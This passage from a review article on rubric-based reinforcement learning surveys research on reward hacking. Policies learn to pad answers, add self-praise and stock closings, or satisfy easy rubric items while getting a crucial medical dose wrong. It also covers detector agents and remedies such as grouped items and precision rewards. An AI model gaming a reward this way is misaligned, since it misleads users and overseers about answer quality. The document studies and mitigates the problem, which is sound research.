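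The practical benefit was small in these runs because the panel's score fell little after its peak. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45–1.81% below when stopping at the highest training reward. The signal also can't detect what the rubric omits, because its target is an answer that satisfies the rubric. The gap can therefore keep closing while the answers get worse in ways no item covers.

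### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking began or which of the judge's weaknesses caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting the weakness themselves. Their system, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the ordinary rubric score:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

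A second judge sets the bonus to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and to 0 otherwise. The policy receives only the total reward, while the researchers can track both parts. They date the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature also appears in a noticeable share of the highest-scoring answers. Because "noticeable" has no fixed threshold, they try 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common result.

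The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with four planted features on each of two tasks, health questions from HealthBench and instruction following. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step when hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
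| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | A three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps before any hacking, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A polite closing was about equally common in both, while self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training makes a feature more common when it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy finds the bonus for that feature sooner. When a feature appears more in bad answers, training discourages it at first.

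The pattern rests on only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency may matter too. The researchers suggest that the other two runs showed no hacking because their features were rare at first. Self-praise may also appear without such a large planted bonus, since He and colleagues observed it in ordinary training.

Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The three-part structure was the exception, probably because it is harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

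The self-praise bonus did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. All three hacked policies finished below the starting model on an instruction-following test. However, the bonus was large, worth half a point when a clean score above half a point counted as success. Natural biases may be weaker and harder to isolate.

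CHERRL can also test hacking detectors, because the step at which hacking starts is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has spread, and narrows down when the spread began. The agent found the hacking in all six runs and cost about five cents per run. Its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same language model. A simpler monitor that examined each checkpoint separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

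All six runs in the test contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent can also identify when hacking began but get the cause wrong. In the health run with the self-praise bonus, a version of the agent using another model placed the start of the hacking within one step but attributed it to a formatting template.

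## How can an answer score higher on its rubric and be worse?

A judge can apply every rubric item correctly and still reward the worse answer if the rubric leaves out something readers care about or combines its item scores badly. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical model they had trained with the strong judge, where judge error was lowest. Their panel of three frontier models compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

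In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

A better judge during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a related comparison, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

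The policy had mostly learned to include more. Training raised the share of presence criteria it met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on items asking for a disclaimer or safety advice, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and one stock sentence can satisfy many of these. The share met for specific claims, which carry about half the weight, rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

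Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through eight stages of training. Answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of false claims rose too. When an answer met more presence criteria, it tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20), but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more claims of about the same reliability. The researchers acknowledge that these are only correlations. They didn't test the cause directly by training a second policy on a rubric with more absence criteria.

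### Are these answers really worse?

No human expert took part in this comparison, and the instructions for the rubric-free judges favoured short answers. Under those instructions, an answer that lists many items with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their share, so one or two wrong claims earn a 5 and three or four earn a 3. If one claim in ten is false in both answers, an answer with ten claims would get a 5 and one with thirty would get a 3. Counting errors makes sense for a patient who might act on any of them, but a doctor checking for overlooked possibilities may prefer the longer answer.

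The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench prompts. Without a rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model in 57% of comparisons, excluding ties, and that model's overall score was only 0.24 points higher. When given the physicians' criteria, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time.

Whether rubric training appears to make answers worse can depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared untrained and rubric-trained versions of Qwen3-4B, using two judges that saw no rubric. On medical prompts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On science prompts, the figures were 1% and 90%, respectively. The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed the extra material against the added length differently.

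The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Ryu and colleagues compared one of their trained policies with its untrained version. The trained policy won 20.7% of the time when the judge used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and 88.6% when it used instructions from another study.

Criteria written by physicians give firmer evidence. HealthBench has criteria specific to each conversation, plus 34 consensus criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the score on the conversation-specific criteria "coverage" and the score on the consensus criteria "appropriateness". After Qwen3-4B was trained on model-written medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

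The trained model answered the test prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion is that a referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. The other is that the answer must ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also applied these criteria, and it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the average physician did (F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.65). The size of the drop depends on the judge, however. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training and 69.8 after. After training, it also passed many more of the criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, so some of the 28-point drop may reflect the kind of error the training judge made. Still, both judges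 recorded a loss on the physicians' consensus criteria. "Worse" is probably a fair description for medical advice, but whether it is fair for science remains an open question.

### How easy points make up for a wrong dose

An answer can score higher on its rubric and be worse partly because few rubric items penalize padding. The weighted sum also lets an answer make up for failing a crucial item by meeting several minor ones.

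The bicarbonate rubric has this fault. Suppose an answer recommends 400 mEq of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours, when the correct dose is about 150, but meets the other six items. It loses 1.0 of the 5.3 points and scores about 0.81. The shorter answer from the earlier example gives the correct dose but scores 0.68, because it leaves out the step-by-step calculation, the patient's blood values and the note on severity. If GRPO samples both answers, it will favour the one with the dangerous dose.

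Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric writer that an answer missing an Essential item is "invalid", but their formula only deducts the item's weight. The rubric writer's original numbers also score the answer with the wrong dose higher, at 17/22 (0.77) compared with 14/22 (0.64) for the correct one.

A developer could put these two answers in the right order by giving the dose a weight above 1.7. For an answer with the correct dose to always beat one without it, the dose would have to weigh more than the other six items combined, which total 4.3. The other items would then make little difference to the reward. Weights may also not work as intended when the judge gives partial marks. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good answers from bad ones by a wide margin on one item and a narrow margin on another, so items with equal weights contribute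 unequally to the reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why training tends to earn points from easy items. Under a weighted sum, meeting an item raises the reward by that item's share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If the two items have the same weight, the policy can gain as much from the reminder with far less learning. This argument is about what the reward favours and doesn't prove that GRPO will always produce a policy that favours easy items.

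To check the argument without training anything, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, high-risk test added 0.3, and deleting the most important advice subtracted 0.9. Both effects are about as small as that of rephrasing the answer, which added 1.1. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice, name one more rubric item, and still earn a higher reward.

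### Items that must hold together

The strictest remedy is to make essential items a condition for any reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if an answer fails one essential item or only partly meets two. The answer with the wrong dose would then score 0, and the correct one would keep its 0.68. But if every answer in a GRPO group gets the dose wrong, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if some came much closer than others. Good answers would also lose their reward if the rubric contained a mistaken essential item.

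*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead has a model label how the rubric items depend on each other. Some are foundations, some are bonuses, and some only determine whether another item applies. This could withhold credit for explaining a dose when the dose itself is wrong, but only if the labels are correct.

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, avoids labelling individual relations. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups, which follow the stages of the task. An answer earns a group's full weight only if it meets every item in the group:

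reward = total weight of the groups fully met / total weight of all groups

The model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. One prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric reduced its 32 rubric items to four groups covering emergency care, possible causes, the expected tests, and clear communication. The emergency group earns no credit if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, no matter what else the answer includes.

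The bicarbonate rubric shows how grouping can help. Suppose the formula, the dose, the reason for partial correction and the warning form one group with a weight of 3.6, and the other three items form a second group with a weight of 1.7. The answer with the correct dose satisfies only the first group and scores 3.6/5.3, or 0.68, while the answer with the wrong dose satisfies only the second and scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32.

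Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the reward. Suppose the policy gives the correct dose 10% of the time and meets each of the other three items in that group 90% of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of giving the correct dose adds 0.019 to the average reward, and the same increase for the warning adds 0.017. With the groups, the increase for the dose adds 0.050 and the increase for the warning adds only 0.006, because the warning adds nothing to the reward unless the dose is correct.

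However, the outcome depends on how the items are grouped. It seems just as natural to put the formula, dose and step-by-step calculation in one group and the explanation, patient's values, severity and warning in another. The short answer with the correct dose would then miss one item in the first group and two in the second, and score 0. The answer with the wrong dose would meet every item in the second group and score 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Under strict grouping, a missing detail can therefore lose as many points as a dangerous error. ProRubric's rewritten descriptions may soften this, since its judge reads a paragraph for each group and gives a single verdict.

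The researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each of several rewards, starting from the same medical rubrics.

| How the researchers computed the reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical items tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus one general item on staying relevant | 34.2 | 33.7 |
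| Groups, with the original wording of the items | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark out of ten for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, plus the general item | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum. Halving the length limit alone cut the average answer length by 42% but barely changed appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical items did not help either, even with formatting and duplicate items removed from the score.

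On medical rubrics, ProRubric was no better than the implicit aggregation that Gunjal and colleagues had already tried, which gives one mark for the whole rubric. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, implicit aggregation scored slightly higher, at 47.6 compared with 45.8. A developer with medical rubrics could therefore get most of the benefit without regrouping anything. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of the loss on a separate measure of appropriateness, while the simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

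The paper attributes the drop mainly to the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to missing items. The results support both explanations. Adding one item for relevance and suitability to the user helped the weighted sum almost as much as grouping did, and it also helped ProRubric. The test favours this item, because it is close to what the consensus criteria measure and had as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Still, a rubric can both leave out relevance and combine its other items badly, and fixing one fault doesn't fix the other.

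Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. Within each group, easy items no longer compensate for hard ones, but the group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. ProRubric answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 with the weighted sum. In the editing test, adding a needless high-risk test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already failed many groups and had no credit there to lose.

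A model may be able to do well on both appropriateness and coverage, although the researchers describe the remaining gap as a trade-off because the untrained model's cautious answers cover little. In their experiments, a model that imitated a set of example answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But imitation also lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 12 points.

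Stopping training early wouldn't have prevented most of the damage under the weighted sum. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8 after 300. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50, then fell to 35.3.

All-or-nothing credit also weakens the training signal. Merging each rubric's criteria into a single group left about two thirds of the GRPO groups with the same reward for every answer, so the policy learned nothing from those prompts. ProRubric also works poorly when readers want an exhaustive list. On ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1, versus 62.9 for the weighted sum.

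### Rewarding what an answer leaves out

Ryu and colleagues focus on padding instead. They compare a rubric reward to recall in information retrieval, the share of wanted material that a search finds. Recall never falls when a search returns more, so engineers pair it with precision, the share of returned material that was wanted. Ryu and colleagues' reward, FORK, adds precision to the rubric score.

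FORK splits an answer into units of roughly one sentence, and a judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it is necessary. To measure necessity, the judge finds the units that help meet each rubric item, and FORK splits that item's one credit equally among them. If three sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a third of a credit. A sentence that helps with several items gets credit from each. The judge sets a credit threshold for the answer, and units with less credit than that count as unnecessary. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

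The reward is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and rubric coverage *R*, with a number β that sets the balance between them:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

When β is 1, precision and coverage count equally, and a larger β favours coverage. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values, so an answer can't make up for very low precision by covering more items.

Take the two bicarbonate answers again, with invented sentence counts. The answer with the wrong dose has 20 sentences, of which 7 are necessary and correct, so its precision is 0.35. The answer with the correct dose has 6 sentences, of which 5 qualify, so its precision is 0.83. With β at 1, the rewards are

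wrong dose: 2 × 0.35 × 0.81 / (0.35 + 0.81) = 0.49

correct dose: 2 × 0.83 × 0.68 / (0.83 + 0.68) = 0.75

The correct answer now wins, but only because the wrong answer is padded. If the wrong answer made the same points in 8 sentences, of which 7 were necessary and correct, its precision would be 0.88 and its reward 0.84, because the wrong dose would count as only one bad sentence. FORK deals with padding and grouping deals with compensation, so a developer may need both, though neither paper tests them together.

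Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts and rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4, which was not used in the training, graded the answers and compared them with the untrained model's, following the same rubric-free instructions.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate against the untrained model | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
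| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric coverage, with two general items added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| The judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three quarters of the gain in coverage and produced answers less than half as long. Setting β to 1.25 raised coverage to 35.8, level with the ordinary rubric reward, at a precision of 49.0. On HealthBench, FORK with β at 1 had almost the same coverage as the ordinary reward (25.2 compared with 25.9), but its win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary reward. On the original medical test prompts, the untrained model met 40.4% of the absence criteria. FORK with β at 1.25 raised this to 42.9%, while the ordinary reward lowered it to 37.2%.

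The two general items in the table checked for necessary content and correct facts, but they hardly helped. This seems to conflict with the success of the added item in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Weight may explain the difference, because the added item counted as much as a whole group. Also, a yes/no item about the entire answer doesn't reward the policy for removing only some of its padding, while precision improves with each needless sentence removed.

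The ordinary reward was a weak baseline here. Its answers averaged 9,195 characters, which suggests that many reached the 2,000-token limit. In one example about allergies and coughing, the policy finished its answer, signed off as "Qwen", and then restarted the answer several times. Any reward that discouraged such repetition would have won many comparisons. The reward based on the judge's overall preference is a stronger baseline, and it won nearly as often as FORK but covered fewer rubric items.

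The test instructions also stress accuracy and brevity, which FORK rewards directly. With instructions from another study, FORK won more often, at 84.8%, so its advantage over the untrained model doesn't depend on the original wording. But several competing methods caught up. The preference-based reward reached 80.8%, and the variant that had won only 20.7% of the time overtook FORK. These tests support adding some measure of precision more clearly than they support FORK's specific measure.

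FORK depends on the judge's verdicts on what is necessary, which are not very reliable. They correlated at only 0.53 with those of frontier models, compared with 0.70 for verdicts on factual correctness. FORK therefore splits credit among sentences instead of asking the judge about necessity directly. When sentences were deleted from 40 answers to test the method, starting with those FORK had marked unnecessary, rubric coverage hardly fell until about 40% of the sentences were gone.

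That check confirms that the deleted sentences added little to the rubric score, but they may still have helped the reader. FORK uses the rubric to decide which sentences are necessary, so it can make an omission from the rubric more harmful. For example, the bicarbonate rubric has no item for repeating the blood tests before giving more. If the answer with the correct dose added this sensible advice, the sentence would earn no credit, precision would fall from 5/6 to 5/7, and the reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.70. The same sentence would not lower the ordinary rubric reward.

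After training on science prompts with β at 1.25, FORK also had lower coverage on ResearchQA than the ordinary reward (58.9 compared with 64.4), though GPT-5.4 preferred FORK's answers to the untrained model's far more often (67.1% compared with 16.1%). Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the reader asked for a survey of the literature or an answer to a question.

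## Do the rubric's author, the judge and the trained model make the same mistakes?

Grouping items or measuring precision changes how a reward combines the judge's verdicts, but neither can correct a mistake that the rubric writer, the judge and the policy all make. Suppose the same model fills all three roles for the bicarbonate question and has learned a wrong first dose, 400 mEq instead of about 150. It writes an item requiring 400 mEq, passes answers that recommend that dose, and usually recommends it too. If every answer in a GRPO group gives 400 mEq, the item cancels out and doesn't affect the update. But if one answer gives the correct dose, it fails the item, and training makes the correct dose less likely.

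A rubric writer can be accurate overall and still fail to correct the policy's errors. If the writer gets 10% of the facts wrong and its errors are independent of the policy's, it is right about 90% of the facts that the policy gets wrong, and the rubric can correct most of them. If the two models instead make exactly the same errors, the writer is right about none of those facts. To be useful for training, the writer and the judge both need to be accurate on the facts that the policy gets wrong.

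The rubric's author, the judge and the trained model probably share only some mistakes, even when one model fills all three roles, because a model's verdicts don't always match its own answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared what ten models generated with how they evaluated the same material, in 3,951 cases based on five benchmarks. How well the two matched varied with the model and the type of test. Repeating an evaluation usually gave the same outcome (a mean stability of 0.923), so most of the contradictions are not random. A judge may therefore catch some mistakes that it would make as a writer, although a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the answer or the verdict is right.

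### Knowledge, taste and family preference

The wrong dose comes from a shared gap in knowledge, which a trusted answer would correct. A shared taste is harder to correct because there is no fact to look up. For example, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 both tended to prefer model-written paper sections to the authors' own, and the only way to tell that this was a fault was to compare their choices with people's.

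A judge may also give higher marks to text from its own model family than to equally good text from another. This would distort a benchmark that compares models from different companies, but it should do less harm in training. All the answers in a GRPO group come from one policy, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. The bias affects training only if some answers resemble the judge's own writing more than others, and then it pushes the policy toward that style.

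### A policy that grades itself

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) used the policy as its own judge. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier HealthBench prompts. At each step, the current version of the policy wrote four answers per prompt and checked each one against the physicians' criteria, one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained models on 1,000 harder prompts.

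| Judge during training | Score from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| A frozen copy of the original model | 0.446 |
| The policy itself, with less random grading | 0.486 |
| The policy itself, with more random grading | 0.500 |

The gain from self-grading therefore remained with a different judge. The policy's agreement with physicians' verdicts also held up during training, so it didn't become a worse judge. It did better than the frozen copy and removed the need for a separate judge.

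However, physicians had written the rubrics for both training and testing. The experiment shows that a policy can make the same mistakes as the judge and still improve a great deal when the criteria come from another source. With 4,000 synthetic prompts and rubrics instead, the policy improved less, which the researchers attribute to lower data quality. Even with the physicians' rubrics, the trained model's answers became less concise, clear and readable. GPT-4.1 could detect this only as far as the physicians' criteria covered it.

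Self-grading doesn't always work, as Plesner and colleagues found with Qwen3 8B. Ye and colleagues, however, got good results with that model, and adding some of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data helped it further. Mei and colleagues saw a collapse after a policy had written its own rubrics for several rounds. Self-grading seems safest when the model is already a fairly good judge and people have written the rubric.

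The untrained Qwen3-32B also gave its own answers a score of 0.288, almost twice what GPT-4.1 gave them. Kimi K2, a model from another company, gave the same answers 0.250, so about 73% of the inflation over GPT-4.1's score also appeared with a judge unrelated to the policy. The rest could be self-preference, or it could reflect Qwen's slightly lower accuracy as a judge (0.670 against physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.693 for Kimi). Ye and colleagues attribute the inflation to errors by weaker judges. A proper test of self-preference would also need Qwen's scores for equally good answers from other models.

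Some evidence from outside rubric grading suggests that a model can miss its own family's faults. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. They built one oracle on a model with a planted fixation on Italian food and another on a model with a planted fixation on military submarines. Each oracle under-detected its own base model's fixation but detected the other model's. A judge reads text rather than internal activity, so this is only an analogy, but it is a reason to choose a judge from a different family than the policy.

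### When judges agree and experts don't

Disagreement within a panel of judges can show where a rubric is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether developers could use this disagreement to repair a rubric without human labels. Their panel had three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. They split each rubric into short clauses and found those on which pairs of judges disagreed most often. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses, using the disputed cases and the judges' explanations. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

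The clearest results came from SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges and is 0 at chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A Kendall correlation measures agreement with the experts.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Contested clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
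| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |

Rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), but agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Han and Kim explain that a contested clause has several possible readings, and the judges' disagreement doesn't show which one the experts meant. The editor picks a reading that the judges then adopt, but it may be the wrong one. The editor also came from the same model family as three of the five judges, which may have made it easier for them to interpret its wording the same way.

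On HealthBench and a set of conversations, the method had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The HealthBench test was weak because the edited criteria covered only 15% of the cases. On all three datasets, the judges agreed slightly less with people after contested clauses were rewritten than after other clauses were, though each difference could be due to chance.

In one of their preliminary checks, judges from different companies made the same mistake. A HealthBench criterion passes an answer only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an invented answer that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that the answer should fail, but then passed it. Adding more absence criteria like this one to rubrics may also add more errors of this kind.

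How closely judges agree can also depend on whether researchers compare their rankings of models or their scores for individual answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three frontier judges scored the output of 32 models on 100 tasks. They ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual answers, which GRPO depends on, correlated at only 0.72 and were least consistent on high-quality answers. The paper also found that giving judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement, so much of that agreement may come from the shared structure.

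The remaining disagreement is still useful, because when two judges split on a yes/no item, one of them must be wrong. On HealthBench, alpha among Han and Kim's five judges was only 0.375, so there were many splits to examine. A panel can therefore catch many mistakes that one judge makes alone. The frontier judges that Peng and colleagues tested shared few of their errors, even though weak and strong judges make similar kinds of error.

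Mixing model families probably reduces shared mistakes, but the evidence is indirect. On SummEval, Han and Kim's three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did (average weighted kappa of 0.707 and 0.578). The gap was smaller on HealthBench (0.410 and 0.378). The two groups also differed in model size, so family may not be the only cause.

### Would several rubric writers cover more?

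*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had models write criteria for judging text and then apply them, in a test called GER-Eval. The models wrote clear criteria that suited each task, and each model applied its own criteria consistently, but the scores became less reliable on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. A model that applies its own rubric consistently may just be repeating its own reading of the task, and reliability fell on the tasks where a shared gap in knowledge would do the most harm.

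According to Chen and colleagues, the criteria in GER-Eval were fragmented across models. This is a reason to use several rubric writers, but the benefit depends on whether they miss the same things. The best method in RubricBench missed about 46% of the items in human-written rubrics. The combined list from three writers with that miss rate would miss only about 10% of the items if their omissions were independent, but still 46% if they all missed the same ones.

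Models that write different criteria don't necessarily cover each other's omissions, and checking whether they do would require comparing what several models omit on the same prompts. In RubricBench, sampling more rubrics from one model helped little. Gunjal and colleagues got similar results from different rubric writers, but their policies may have been too weak to reveal differences between the rubrics. A second model family may be more useful for supplying sample answers, which helped Shen and colleagues, than for writing more rubrics.

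### Do models share experts' research judgment?

Research proposals are a good test of taste because nobody can look up which one is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how often models choose the same AI safety proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

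Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs. The other frontier models did no better than chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two newer models also scored near chance and one scored below it.

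Scores near chance don't prove that the models share a bias, since they could all be wrong about different pairs. But Baig and colleagues found a common bias. The models had the same rubric as the researchers, with an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but they focused on this anyway. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. A rubric writer with the same bias will fill the rubric with items about answering the prompt, and the judge will have no reason to correct for it.

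The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model.

The experts' choices are an imperfect standard too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models used few tokens and had no web search. The 77% also applies only to pairs chosen because a researcher saw a clear difference.

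In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) used later publications as the standard instead. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Publication doesn't prove quality, but it doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

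Models do much better when an experiment can correct them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight research problems, and a separate agent ran the experiments and reported the results. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments with this feedback is a different skill from choosing between untried proposals. The result suggests that the weakness in *TASTE* is not a general inability to do research, and that measured results can supply feedback that another model's opinion can't.

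### Which checks are independent?

A check is independent if it brings in information that the rubric writer, judge and trained model don't already share. Outside material can supply such information even when a model writes the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues got it from reference answers, and Dhole got it from retrieved expert rubrics.

Human labels can do the same for the wording of a rubric. *GrowLoop* (2026) revised a rubric for judging conversations until it fitted experts' labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro then agreed with the experts on 86.0% of 200 answers and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83.6%, so the choice of model family made little difference once people had settled what the rubric meant. These were the same answers used to revise the rubric, so agreement on new answers could be lower.

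| Check | What it adds | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the same judge again | Nothing beyond removing chance variation | Every error the judge repeats |
| A panel from several companies, using the same rubric | Partly independent verdicts | Rubric omissions and errors common to all the judges |
| Rubric-free judging by another model | Qualities outside the rubric | Tastes and gaps in knowledge that models share |
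| Physicians' rubrics with a model as judge | Independent criteria | Judge errors and whatever the physicians left out |
| A reference answer | Facts the models may lack | Anything the reference omits |
| A test with exact answers | Independent answers and scoring | Qualities the test doesn't measure |
| Blind comparison by outside experts | Independent criteria and verdicts | Faults that experts overlook or disagree about |
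| The result of an experiment | A measured outcome | Questions that no experiment can settle |

The first three checks use only models, so they can look more independent than they are. A panel is still useful when its members disagree, because the disagreement shows a developer where to use scarce expert time. Han and Kim recommend using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels, or the original instructions to annotators, to decide what those clauses should mean. A panel can't flag a mistake that all its members make, but a developer can find such mistakes by having experts check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

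## Does revising the rubric reduce reward hacking?

When an expert finds a fault that the rubric misses, the developer still has to change the reward so that training stops encouraging that fault. Some developers repair rubrics before training, some revise them while the policy learns, and some hide part of the rubric at each training step. These methods usually reduce reward hacking, but in most experiments much of it remains, and nearly all the evidence comes from model judges.

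### Why a fixed rubric loses value

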